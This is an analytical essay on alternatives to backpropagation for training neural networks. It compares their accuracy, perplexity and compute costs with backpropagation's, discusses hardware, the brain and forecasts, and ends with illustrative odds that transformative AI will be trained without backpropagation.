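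Earlier local methods give each helper its own output table, which turns activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In SOLO, all the helpers use a read-only copy of the final module's table from the previous step. The top of the network can therefore influence the lower modules without sending them an error. Apart from that delay and a learned scaling factor, the signals that reach module $k$ are

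$$\text{backpropagation: } M_k^{\top} W^{\top} \delta, \qquad \text{SOLO: } J_k^{\top} W^{\top} \delta_k$$

where $W$ is the shared table, $M_k$ and $J_k$ are the Jacobians of the later modules and of the helper, and $\delta$ and $\delta_k$ are the errors in their predictions. Sharing the table makes the middle factor match. The table below gives perplexity on Wikipedia text after training on 15 billion tokens.

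| Parameters | Backpropagation | SOLO, two modules | SOLO, four modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 28.0 | 29.1 | 31.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 21.6 | 22.3 | 23.6 |
| 2 billion | 20.9 | 21.6 | 22.2 |

Closing the two-module gap would take about 16% more compute for the smallest model and 15% more for the largest, assuming the backpropagation exponent that Filipovich and colleagues fitted. The helpers add another 11 to 13%. With four modules, the extra compute falls from about 56% for the smallest model to 31% for the largest, before counting the helpers. But every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the largest had 7.5 tokens per parameter and the smallest had 44. The trend might differ if the training data grew with the model.

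SOLO's main advantage is in training across several chips. On a 96-layer model spread over eight chips, it processed up to 1.44 times as much text per second as a standard backpropagation schedule. On the 24-layer models, it ran at only 0.72 to 0.91 times that schedule's speed at the same batch sizes.

### The strongest result for each method

The next table compares SOLO with the other methods, using their best results that have a backpropagation baseline from the same paper. Some of the compute figures are rough operation counts, and others are measured times.

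| Method and source | Network and parameters | Task | Score | Backpropagation | Training cost relative to backpropagation | Backpropagation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target propagation (Ernoult and colleagues, 2022) | Six-layer convolutional network | ImageNet at 32 × 32 | 36.8% | 37.5% | Over 10 times | None, but learns the same backward weights |
| Fixed random feedback (Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout, 2021) | ResNet-18, 12 million | ImageNet | 14.8% | 69.6% | About the same | None |
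| Weight mirror (Akrout and colleagues, 2019) | ResNet-50, 26 million | ImageNet | 76.6% | 77.1% | About 1.7 times | None, but learns the same backward weights |
| Direct feedback, images (Lin and colleagues, 2026) | ViT-Tiny, 6 million | ImageNet | 66.3% | 73.6% | About 1.3 times (on ResNet-32) | Inside three modules |
| Direct feedback, language (Caillon and colleagues, 2026) | Six-block transformer, about 19 million plus embeddings | WikiText-103 | Perplexity 33.1 | Perplexity 29.8 | 1.1 to 1.2 times | Inside blocks, plus one full step per epoch |
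| Forward-forward (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) | VGG8 | ImageNet | 23.0% | 46.2% | Up to a third less | None between layers |
| Local losses on large modules (Yin and colleagues, 2026) | Transformer, 2 billion | Wikipedia text | Perplexity 21.6 | Perplexity 20.9 | 1.1 times | Inside two modules |
| Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation (Kerjan and colleagues, 2026) | Ten-layer convolutional network, about 63 million | ImageNet | 66.2% | 67.7% | 12 times | None, but settles to nearly the same gradient |
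| Random perturbations, from scratch (Allaire and colleagues, 2025) | GPT-2 Small, 125 million | Web text | Perplexity 1,040 | Perplexity 33 | 25 times | None |
| Evolution strategies, from scratch (Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) | Six-layer recurrent network | MiniPile text | 3.40 bits per byte | 3.58 (a transformer) | About 180 times | None |
| Evolution strategies, fine-tuning (Qiu and colleagues, 2025) | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Countdown | 66.8% | 55.1% | Same number of scored examples | Pretrained weights |

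No method in the table has trained a network from scratch on a large task and performed nearly as well as backpropagation while using similar computing resources and no backpropagation. Weight mirror comes closest, but Kunin and colleagues could not reproduce its ResNet-18 result.

### Harder tasks and later years

For most methods, the gap to backpropagation grows as the task gets harder. This table gives it in percentage points.

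| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Full ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference target propagation (2018) | 7.1 | – | 26.9 |
| Feedback alignment (2018) | 5.0 | – | 21.7 |
| Adaptive spatial goodness encoding (2025) | 1.2 | 3.8 | 23.1 |
| Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation (2026) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The networks also changed between tasks, so task difficulty is not the only cause. In the 2018 tests, the ImageNet gap could not have exceeded 28.6 points, because backpropagation scored only that much.

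Local objectives on large modules are an exception, at least as networks grow. With four modules, SOLO trailed backpropagation on ImageNet by 1.5 points with ResNet-50 but by only 0.3 with the deeper ResNet-101. Evolution strategies show no steady trend with model size either. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, evolution strategies led reinforcement learning by 14, 23, 28 and 12 points on the four Qwen models, from smallest to largest.

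The gap between the alternatives and backpropagation on the same task has also shrunk over time, though unevenly. On full ImageNet, feedback alignment reached a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy in 2018, and weight mirror nearly matched backpropagation a year later. Fixed random feedback has improved little since. On WikiText-103, direct feedback's perplexity fell from 52.0 in 2020 to 42.3 in 2026, against the same backpropagation baseline of 29.8, because Caillon and colleagues trained the feedback weights.

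Accuracy alone can misrepresent this progress. According to figures collected by Kerjan and colleagues, equilibrium propagation's accuracy on ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels rose from 36.5% in 2022 to 46.0% in 2024. Their own five-layer network scored only 40.0% in 2026, but that was within 0.2 points of backpropagation on the same network.

### Do the methods that scale follow the gradient?

Among methods that train from scratch without any backpropagation, those that nearly match it on large image tasks all approximate the true gradient. In ResNet-50, weight mirror's error signals stayed close to the true ones, while those from fixed random feedback were nearly at right angles to the true ones in most layers. Yin and colleagues found that better alignment also went with lower perplexity in a 40-million-parameter language model. Fixed random output tables gave an alignment of 0.32 and a perplexity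 of 98.9, separate learned tables gave 0.52 and 75.3, and the shared table gave 0.70 and 70.6. Backpropagation reached a perplexity of 67.1.

This pattern arises partly because researchers chose today's networks, optimizers and learning rates for how well they work with the gradient. A method that reproduces the gradient benefits from those choices.

Local objectives are a partial exception, since each module follows the exact gradient of its own loss, which can differ from the gradient of the final loss. In one of SOLO's diagnostic tests, a new model used a frozen output table from a finished SOLO run. Its alignment was similar to that of ordinary SOLO, but its perplexity was 65.4, better than backpropagation's. The comparison was unfair because the table had already learned from the same text, but alignment alone cannot explain the difference in perplexity. Evolution strategies are a much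 bigger exception. They improved a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model with an estimated alignment below 0.0001.

### What accuracy and alignment can hide

A network can also have positive alignment and respectable accuracy when its deeper layers have learned nothing useful. In June 2026, Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026), in *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, compared trained networks with a baseline whose middle blocks kept their random starting weights. Only the input layer, the normalization and the final classifier learned. On CIFAR-10, a small residual network gave these results:

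| Training method | Accuracy | Average alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 60.7% | about 1 |
| Middle blocks frozen | 34.9% | – |
| Feedback alignment | 34.5% | 0.48 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 29.7% | 0.19 |

Training the middle blocks with either kind of random feedback was no better than freezing them. In a small vision transformer it was far worse, with feedback alignment reaching 16.3% and direct feedback alignment 25.6%, compared with 57.0% when the blocks were frozen.

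Hao and colleagues found two reasons why alignment failed to reveal the problem. One is that an average can hide large differences between layers. In a four-block network, feedback alignment had an alignment of 0.95 in the deepest block but about 0.01 in the shallowest. Direct feedback alignment did well only near the input.

The alignment measurement can also fail. Random feedback made the activations grow, in one case to about 10<sup>8</sup>. A final normalization layer then shrank the true gradient in proportion, to about 10<sup>−9</sup>. Software usually keeps the denominator of a cosine from falling below 10<sup>−8</sup>, so the reported alignment was no longer a meaningful comparison of two directions.

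They propose three checks, to go with alignment figures for every layer:

- **Scale stability:** no block should make the activations more than 50 times larger.
- **Reference validity:** the true gradient at the deepest layer should be at least ten times the software's floor.
- **Depth utility:** the trained network should beat the frozen version by at least 2 percentage points.

A method fails if it misses both of the first two checks or if it misses the third. The third check applies only where backpropagation beats the frozen network. On CIFAR-100, backpropagation passed every check, and both feedback methods failed.

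Even valid alignment figures were a poor way to rank the methods. Hao and colleagues added a penalty on large activations and tested two more training signals. State Bridge learns to predict the network's final hidden state from each layer's activations, and Credit Bridge learns to predict a single score.

| Training signal, with the penalty | Alignment in deep layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| State Bridge | 0.32 | 45.3% |
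| Feedback alignment | 0.42 | 36.9% |
| Credit Bridge | 0.68 | 36.0% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 0.15 | 36.0% |

Credit Bridge had more than twice the alignment of State Bridge, but its accuracy was 9 points lower. This may be because alignment describes a single step, while accuracy depends on the combined effect of thousands of steps.

These tests used small image networks and the same training recipe for every method, and that recipe may have suited backpropagation best. With the penalty, feedback alignment beat the frozen network by 2 points. The 2020 language experiments also included a check similar to the third one, which direct feedback alignment easily passed.

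### Removing backpropagation step by step

Several experiments varied the amount of backpropagation while keeping the method the same. In every row below, performance falls as the groups of layers get smaller.

| Method and test | Whole network | Larger groups | Smaller groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear direct feedback, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 85.4% (4 modules) | 81.5% (16 modules) |
| Covariance-aware goodness (Jiang and colleagues), ImageNet-100 | 87.6% | 84.0% (4 layers each) | 73.0% (1 layer each) |
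| SOLO, ImageNet with ResNet-50 | 76.5% | 76.2% (2 modules) | 75.0% (4 modules) |
| SOLO, 2-billion-parameter transformer | Perplexity 20.9 | 21.6 (2 modules) | 22.2 (4 modules) |
| GrAPE, WikiText-103 | Perplexity 29.8 | 42.3 (feedback per block) | 81.1 (feedback per sub-layer) |

Smaller groups can also require more compute. Yin and colleagues did not try eight modules because the extra helpers would have increased compute per token by 89% in their smallest model. Occasional full steps of backpropagation, by contrast, improve performance, as GrAPE's calibration steps showed.

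The methods that rebuild the gradient are exceptions to this pattern. Weight mirror, predictive coding with small nudges, and the best version of target propagation use no backpropagation across the network and stay within 1.5 points of it, but they need extra computation. Local objectives are a smaller exception on Tiny ImageNet, where covariance-aware goodness in four-layer blocks matched backpropagation.

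Methods that neither use backpropagation nor rebuild its gradient do much worse at training networks from scratch. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2026) trained a small transformer on Shakespeare's plays for 48 hours using random changes instead of derivatives. The model predicted one character at a time from a set of 65, and its output mixed real words with invented ones such as "prouchile".

Evolution strategies can drop backpropagation from fine-tuning, but they still depend on weights that it produced.

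### Why the comparisons are often unfair

Weak baselines make many alternatives look better than they are. Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with a transformer trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. GRPO scored far higher when Abdi and colleagues ran it than when Qiu and colleagues did. An easy or artificial task can have the same effect, as Chen showed for forward-forward.

Other choices favor backpropagation. Its users have spent decades finding suitable architectures, optimizers and learning-rate schedules, and other methods may need different ones. The Muon optimizer raised feedback alignment's accuracy by 10 points in one network. In another, changing Adam's settings and the learning-rate schedule nearly halved the perplexity of direct feedback alignment. Kerjan and colleagues tuned the learning rate and other shared settings before those specific to equilibrium propagation,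 and their code for equilibrium propagation was unoptimized.

Short training runs can also understate how well a slow method would eventually perform. This may have affected the 2018 target propagation tests and the forward-forward runs on ImageNet. But needing much longer training is a disadvantage, and comparing methods at equal compute is a fair way to measure it.

The best answer to this problem is a curve showing how loss falls with compute. Among the experiments in the main table and those behind it, only Filipovich and colleagues, in their work on direct feedback alignment, fit compute exponents for both an alternative and backpropagation. Most of the other results are single points, which cannot show whether a small gap would stay small at a thousand times the compute.

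On balance, publication bias probably makes the alternatives look better than they are. Researchers have little reason to write up a new learning rule that failed, and they can choose the network and task on which a rule does best. Failed replications, like those of weight mirror and forward direct feedback alignment, suggest that some published results depend on favorable settings. But a company that found a better training method might keep it secret, which would bias the public record the other way.

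### The survey's claim and what would refute it

In their August 2026 survey, Al Mubasher and Awad claim that only backpropagation and methods that closely follow its gradient or pass errors through the network have been demonstrated at the largest scales. They argue that strictly local rules scale much less well. They define these as rules that propagate no error signal through the network, not even through random or learned feedback weights. Their examples include Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together.

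They also say they would revise the claim if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or on a GPT-class language model, with comparable training compute.

The survey's evidence table has no rows for direct feedback alignment, block-wise local learning or evolution strategies. It also compares a forward-forward score of 26.2% with 76.2% for a ResNet-50 from another paper, which makes the gap look like 50 points. The forward-forward paper's own comparison, on VGG8, showed a gap of 23 points.

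The table lists no full-ImageNet result for predictive coding or equilibrium propagation, although Kerjan and colleagues published one in June 2026, the month of the survey's last comprehensive search. That result does not meet the threshold, because the output error still travels down the network as the layers settle, so the method is not strictly local by the survey's definition. It also scored 1.5 points below backpropagation and took 12 times as long. If anything, the result supports the claim, since the method scaled by closely approximating the gradient.

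SOLO, which appeared after the survey, comes much closer on performance and compute but fails the locality test, because errors pass through up to 12 layers inside each module. Evolution strategies are harder to classify. They arguably meet the definition as worded, because they send no error through the network, only a single reward that applies to every weight. But their competitive results at billions of parameters come from fine-tuning, and the total compute for those models includes pretraining with backpropagation.

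## What the record implies for the odds of transformative AI without backpropagation

A prediction that somebody will train transformative AI without backpropagation could mean at least three things, and they have very different odds.

| Claim | What would make it true | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| No stage of training uses backpropagation | A developer trains a transformative model from start to finish with another method | Weight mirror and equilibrium propagation on ImageNet |
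| Pretraining does not use it | Another method handles pretraining, though backpropagation may fine-tune the model afterwards | EGGROLL's small recurrent language model |
| Some stage does not use it | Backpropagation pretrains the model and, for example, evolution strategies fine-tune it | Evolution strategies on language models with up to 14 billion parameters |

The claim that no stage uses backpropagation must have the lowest odds, because if it is true, so are the other two. The claim that at least one stage doesn't use backpropagation has the highest odds. Here a stage counts only if it teaches the model something new, because the claim would be almost trivial if it covered steps such as averaging the weights of several finished models.

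Block-wise methods don't count toward any of the claims, because they still use backpropagation inside every module. A developer could pretrain a leading model with something like SOLO, without ever sending an error through the whole network, and this is considerably more likely than pretraining with no backpropagation at all. Most of the arguments that follow are about pretraining, because that is when a model gets most of its knowledge.

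### How developers train large models today

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one of the largest open models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for any one token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, applied to the active parameters, its pretraining took about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is about 54,000 times as many as the largest SOLO run, which took 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> by the same rule.

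At every step, DeepSeek's program computes the gradient of the loss for each table of weights and hands it to an optimizer. For most of the weights this is Muon, which averages the gradient with recent ones and then gives all its directions equal strength. It does so by repeated matrix multiplication. If a direction has strength $s$, each round changes it to

$$s \leftarrow a\,s + b\,s^3 + c\,s^5$$

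The first eight rounds use coefficients of 3.4445, −4.775 and 2.0315, which quickly strengthen weak directions. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 in one round. The last two rounds use 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which bring every strength very close to 1. All of this happens after backpropagation has computed the gradient. AdamW, a variant of Adam, updates the remaining weights, also starting from the gradient.

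The later stages of training also rely on backpropagation. DeepSeek trained a set of specialist models with ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO, then trained the final model to match the specialists' predictions on text the final model had written. None of the steps described would satisfy even the weaker claim that some stage of training does without backpropagation.

Other open developers also get the gradient from backpropagation, though they are changing what they do with it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters that were trained with AdamW, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that used mainly Muon throughout training. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares Muon with another new optimizer, SOAP, on models with up to 72 billion parameters.

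Network designs have changed far more than training has. Al Mubasher and Awad list attention, networks that compress a long text into a running state, networks that evolve in continuous time and networks that communicate in spikes. Backpropagation or a close relative trains nearly all of them at the largest scales. It has lasted through so many changes of architecture, which suggests that it would probably outlast the transformer too.

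The companies with the strongest closed models publish much less about their methods. They could have a secret replacement for backpropagation, but they hire from the same pool of researchers and buy many of the same chips, so they probably train in broadly the same way.

### What an alternative could still save

An alternative that learned slightly less from each token could still be worth adopting if it saved enough memory, time or energy. But engineers can already get much of this saving while keeping backpropagation.

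Training can use much less memory without replacing backpropagation. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes cutting the memory needed to train DeepSeek-V3 from 199.5 gigabytes per chip to under 80, a saving of about 60%. The software recomputes some activations, moves others to the computer's main memory, and stores the optimizer's running averages less precisely. The forward-forward variant of Jiang and colleagues saved 39 to 48% on a much smaller network, compared with backpropagation that used none of these measures.

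DeepSeek recomputes most of the values passed between layers but avoids repeating operations that take a lot of computation. Its programmers mark tables of numbers that the chip should not keep, and the software finds the smallest calculation that will restore each one during the backward pass. Local training can still save more memory, but recomputation makes the extra saving much less valuable.

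Backward locking matters most when a developer spreads a network's layers over several chips, since each chip must wait for work from its neighbors. The usual solution is to cut each batch into smaller pieces and send them through one after another, so that one chip can run a piece forward while another runs an earlier piece backward. With $p$ chips in a row and $m$ pieces, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for this share of the time:

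$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

With 8 chips and a batch split into 16 pieces, the chips are idle 30% of the time, and removing all the waiting would make training 1.44 times as fast. With 64 pieces, the idle share falls to 10% and the possible speedup to 1.11 times. Large models train on very large batches, which can be split into many pieces. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batches held 94.4 million tokens, or about 23,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens. DeepSeek also overlaps forward work, backward work and communication between chips, which reduces the remaining delay.

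Energy use is harder to judge because few studies measure how much a method needs to reach a given loss. Lower-precision arithmetic is one way to save energy, and it works with backpropagation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that Nvidia pretrained a 108-layer model with many of its multiplications in 4-bit numbers. To check whether this hurt quality, Nvidia branched off three short runs that used 16-bit numbers instead. Their training loss differed from the main run's by less than 0.4% on average.

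A fixed saving also loses its value as training grows if the method has a weaker compute exponent, as direct feedback alignment does.

### The hardware lottery and the cost of switching

Backpropagation may owe part of its lead to luck. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Backpropagation itself once lost out for this reason. Most of the ideas behind deep learning existed by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at the large matrix multiplications that backpropagation needs. Deep networks took off only after researchers started using graphics chips built for video games. In 2012, one project used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognize cats. A year later, another group did this with two cores and four graphics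 chips.

Chip designers have since specialized their chips for the operations that today's networks use, which makes it more expensive to try anything else. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image network that passes information between layers in an unusual way. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI accelerators. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that in generative AI, chips made for transformers might similarly hold back rivals such as text diffusion.

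This argument explains slow training better than it explains bad results. Feedback alignment, predictive coding and forward-forward mostly use the same matrix multiplications as backpropagation, so chips run them well enough. Chips also can't explain why a network reaches 15% accuracy on ImageNet instead of 70% after the same number of updates. Filipovich and colleagues measured compute in operations rather than hours, and direct feedback alignment still improved more slowly than backpropagation.

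Current hardware may even favor some of the alternatives. Companies need huge numbers of chips to run trained models, and evolution strategies could use the same chips in almost the same way.

A more serious bias is that researchers chose architectures and settings to suit backpropagation. Some alternatives improved with simple retuning, which suggests how much this bias matters.

Switching from backpropagation to a somewhat better method would still be expensive. Nvidia's software has separate, carefully tuned code for the forward pass, for sending errors backward and for computing weight gradients, and a new method might need its own tuned code. If it also needed its own chip, designing one would take two to three years and cost $30 million to $80 million, by Hooker's figures. Such a chip pays off only if people use it for more than three years.

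The developer would also be risking a very expensive training run. Both DeepSeek and the K2-Horizon team saw sudden jumps in the loss and had to return to earlier versions of their models. DeepSeek found that it could prevent the jumps by using slightly outdated weights to decide which parts of the network handle each token. This slowed training by about 20%, so the program turns it on only for a while after a jump. A company that works to avoid a 20% slowdown won't accept a method that takes 12 times as long, as predictive coding with equilibrium propagation did on ImageNet.

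Developers change their methods when the benefit is clear. Researchers introduced the Muon optimizer in 2024, and two years later DeepSeek was using it to train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. But Muon uses the same gradient as the optimizer it replaced, so DeepSeek could keep nearly everything else. A replacement for backpropagation would need a larger advantage to spread as fast.

### The brain as a counterexample

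The human brain learns language and much else, and nobody has found that it uses backpropagation. Hooker contrasts the global updates of deep networks with the brain's local ones, and notes that the brain's roughly 85 billion neurons run on as little power as an electric shaver. If the brain learns all this without backpropagation, some other learning rule must work at a large scale.

One reply is that the brain may compute something close to the gradient. In *Backpropagation and the Brain* (2020), Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and three colleagues argued that feedback connections could shift the activity of neurons, and that the differences between the shifted and original activity could serve as local error signals. They reason that evolution would probably favor "getting as close as possible to computing the gradients" (quoted in Yuan, 2020, *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation*).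 Equilibrium propagation works on a similar principle. If the brain does this, it carries out much the same calculation as backpropagation in a different way.

Hinton has changed his mind about backpropagation several times. In 1986 he and two co-authors conceded that it was not a plausible model of the brain. In 2017 he told Axios that he was deeply suspicious of backpropagation and that the field might have to start again. In 2020 he argued that the brain approximates it, and in 2022 he proposed forward-forward. In 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that backpropagation might be better than whatever the brain does, because language models store far more knowledge than any person does, with far fewer connections.

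The brain argument also gives little reason to expect a replacement for backpropagation before transformative AI arrives, though it is a good reason to believe that one is possible. Even if the brain's rule is completely different from backpropagation, it works together with wiring that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years shaping, and it runs on cells that are nothing like a graphics chip. Neuroscientists might take decades to identify the rule, and engineers might then find that it runs badly on anything they can build.

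### Has anyone really tried?

Backpropagation has received far more money and compute than all its alternatives combined. Most tests of the alternatives come from small teams training small networks, so the failure of these methods may be only weak evidence against them.

The failure to find a competitive replacement for backpropagation is stronger evidence against one if past research was likely to find it. Suppose that before looking at the record, someone gives a 20% chance that such a replacement exists and is within reach. If past research had a 30% chance of finding a replacement if one existed, the failure lowers that estimate to 15%, and if it had an 80% chance, the failure lowers the estimate to 5%.

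The history of backpropagation supports the more forgiving view, since deep networks looked like a dead end for decades and then succeeded when they got enough compute. But more compute improved backpropagation relative to its competitors of the time, such as hand-written rules, whereas most of today's alternatives fall further behind backpropagation as tasks get harder.

Cost is also a poor explanation for the lack of scaling curves. The largest model that Filipovich and colleagues trained had 509 million parameters and took about 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations with full backpropagation. One A100 chip, running at 40% of its peak of 312 trillion operations per second, could train it in a little over eight days. A university group could therefore fit a compute exponent for most of the methods covered so far, and a company could extend the curve to a hundred times as much compute with about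 830 chip-days per run.

Few people have done this, so cheap and informative experiments remain undone and a good method could have gone unnoticed. But the lack of experiments also suggests that people who know these methods well don't expect the curves to look good. There is a large incentive to find something better, since even a 10% saving on training a leading model would be worth a great deal of money.

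On balance, the record is strong evidence against the methods researchers have tested at several sizes, such as fixed random feedback, but much weaker evidence against methods nobody has invented yet.

### New hardware and automated research

Analog hardware could completely change how much computation these methods need, since equilibrium propagation would require little on a device that settles into equilibrium by itself. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes that researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it, and recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chips before they are widely available. One of its examples is the 2020 work on direct feedback alignment by Launay and colleagues.

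The main difficulty is how long new hardware takes to develop. Hooker cites lead times of 10 to 20 years for hardware based on new materials, so a program that started in 2027 would produce it between 2037 and 2047. Analog devices made from existing materials could come sooner, but so far they have trained only very small networks. Hardware alone also does not solve the learning problem. Al Mubasher and Awad note that brain-like chips suit sparse, spiking networks, but that the spiking networks that scale best still learn from surrogate gradients, which replace the missing derivative of a spike with a smooth approximation. A company could also train its models with backpropagation on digital chips and use analog chips only to run them.

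AI systems might also find a new learning rule. The search would suit them because many experiments in this field take only hours on a single chip and produce a clear score. Such research requires writing code that nobody has written before, and in October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models were not very good at this. That judgment is now over a year old. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters underestimated progress over the 18 months to October 2026.

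Experts disagree about how much automated research would speed up progress. METR (2025), a group that measures AI capabilities, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. METR did so because some people expect the acceleration to transform the economy and others doubt it.

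Even if AI greatly accelerates research, a replacement for backpropagation might come too late to matter here. AI that can invent a better learning rule than thousands of human researchers have found may already be transformative, or nearly so, and backpropagation will almost certainly have trained it. The new rule would then train its successors. Automated research raises the odds of transformative AI without backpropagation only if AI can make such a discovery at least a year or two before AI transforms society, and if the developer switches in that time. Meanwhile, the AI systems doing this research would also be improving backpropagation.

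### What forecasters have said

No published forecast appears to give a probability that backpropagation will be replaced, though Karpathy comes closest. When Patel asked what AI would look like in ten years, he guessed that people would still be "training giant neural networks with a forward backward pass" and gradient descent, but at a much larger scale. He reasoned from the previous ten years. Transformers did not exist in 2015, but researchers already trained deep networks this way. He had also rebuilt a 1989 image network and found that 33 years of better algorithms halved its error, while further gains took more data and computation.

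Hooker was more open to a change of approach in 2020, and thought the next breakthrough might need a different combination of algorithm, software and hardware. She gave no odds either. Much of the progress since then has come from larger networks trained with backpropagation.

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 researchers said in March 2025 that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026). A researcher could give that answer because they think AI needs a better memory or new kinds of data, and still expect backpropagation to train it. The survey is therefore not clear evidence that the field expects to replace backpropagation, though it is sometimes taken that way.

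There are many more forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He sets a fairly low bar for minimal AGI, which is an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later.

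The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a much higher bar. A commercial system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

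Another question in the survey comes closer to transformative AI than either milestone does. It asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to a level comparable to electricity and another 35% to higher levels, the lowest of which was agriculture. An effect as large as the industrial revolution's would probably fall somewhere from the electricity level up.

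It is hard to know how much weight each forecast deserves. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress the most, that AI experts had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, which is a reason to put more weight on early dates. But 18 months is a short test for forecasts that extend to 2065, and Legg's company would benefit if people believed the early dates.

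### A rough calculation

The table calculates the chance that transformative AI will be pretrained without backpropagation. For each period, it multiplies the chance that transformative AI arrives in that period by the chance that another method has replaced backpropagation in pretraining by then. Every input is illustrative, including the assumption that transformative AI will arrive eventually.

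| Period | Chance of arrival, slower case | Chance of arrival, faster case | Chance of a replacement by then | Contribution, slower case | Contribution, faster case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 2030–2045 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| Later | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4% | 1% |
| Total | 1 | 1 | – | 6% | about 2.6% |

Moving the arrival dates earlier cuts the total by more than half, although the chances of a replacement stay the same. Much later dates raise it. If the Forecasting Research Institute's expert medians described transformative AI, interpolating between the figures for 2039 and 2050 would give about a 39% chance of arrival by 2045. The total would then be 13 to 14%, depending on how the 39% is divided between the first two periods.

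The scaling record is most useful for estimating the chance that another method replaces backpropagation before 2030. A new method would have to grow from small experiments to runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about three years, and no alternative has come close to backpropagation's performance in language pretraining, even at a hundred-thousandth of that compute. This record is a good reason to put the chance far below 7%, the estimate from a crude rule that treats today as a random moment in backpropagation's lifetime. Backpropagation has dominated neural network training for roughly 40 years, so the rule gives it a 40/43 chance of lasting another three.

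For 2030 to 2045, the same crude rule gives a 32% chance of a replacement by the end of the period. The record supports a lower figure here too, because it counts against the best-known methods, but 15 years is long enough for new ones to appear. If a method without backpropagation matched backpropagation's compute exponent over a thousandfold range of compute, that would be a good reason to raise the 5% substantially.

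The record is little help in estimating the figure for the years after 2045, which depends on analog hardware, neuroscience and research that nobody has started. Yet that figure accounts for two thirds of the total in the slower case. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 would double that total to 12%. In the faster case, the same change would raise the total from 2.6% to only about 4%.

The chance that backpropagation is replaced is partly related to when transformative AI arrives, even though the arrival dates are not based on the scaling record. If AI trained with backpropagation stopped improving, transformative AI would come later, and developers would search much harder for an alternative. This is one reason to make the chance of a replacement much larger in the last period than in the others.

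The same approach gives rough odds for the other two claims. Even if developers used another method for pretraining, they might keep backpropagation for fine-tuning, where it is convenient and well understood. If they were equally likely to keep it or drop it, the odds that no stage uses backpropagation would be about 1 to 3%.

The odds are much better that some stage of training will not use backpropagation. With illustrative chances of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4 for the three periods, the overall probability is about 21% in the slower case and 14% in the faster one. Evolution strategies already rival GRPO in some tests on models with billions of parameters. It would be enough for a leading developer to find them worth using for one step of fine-tuning.
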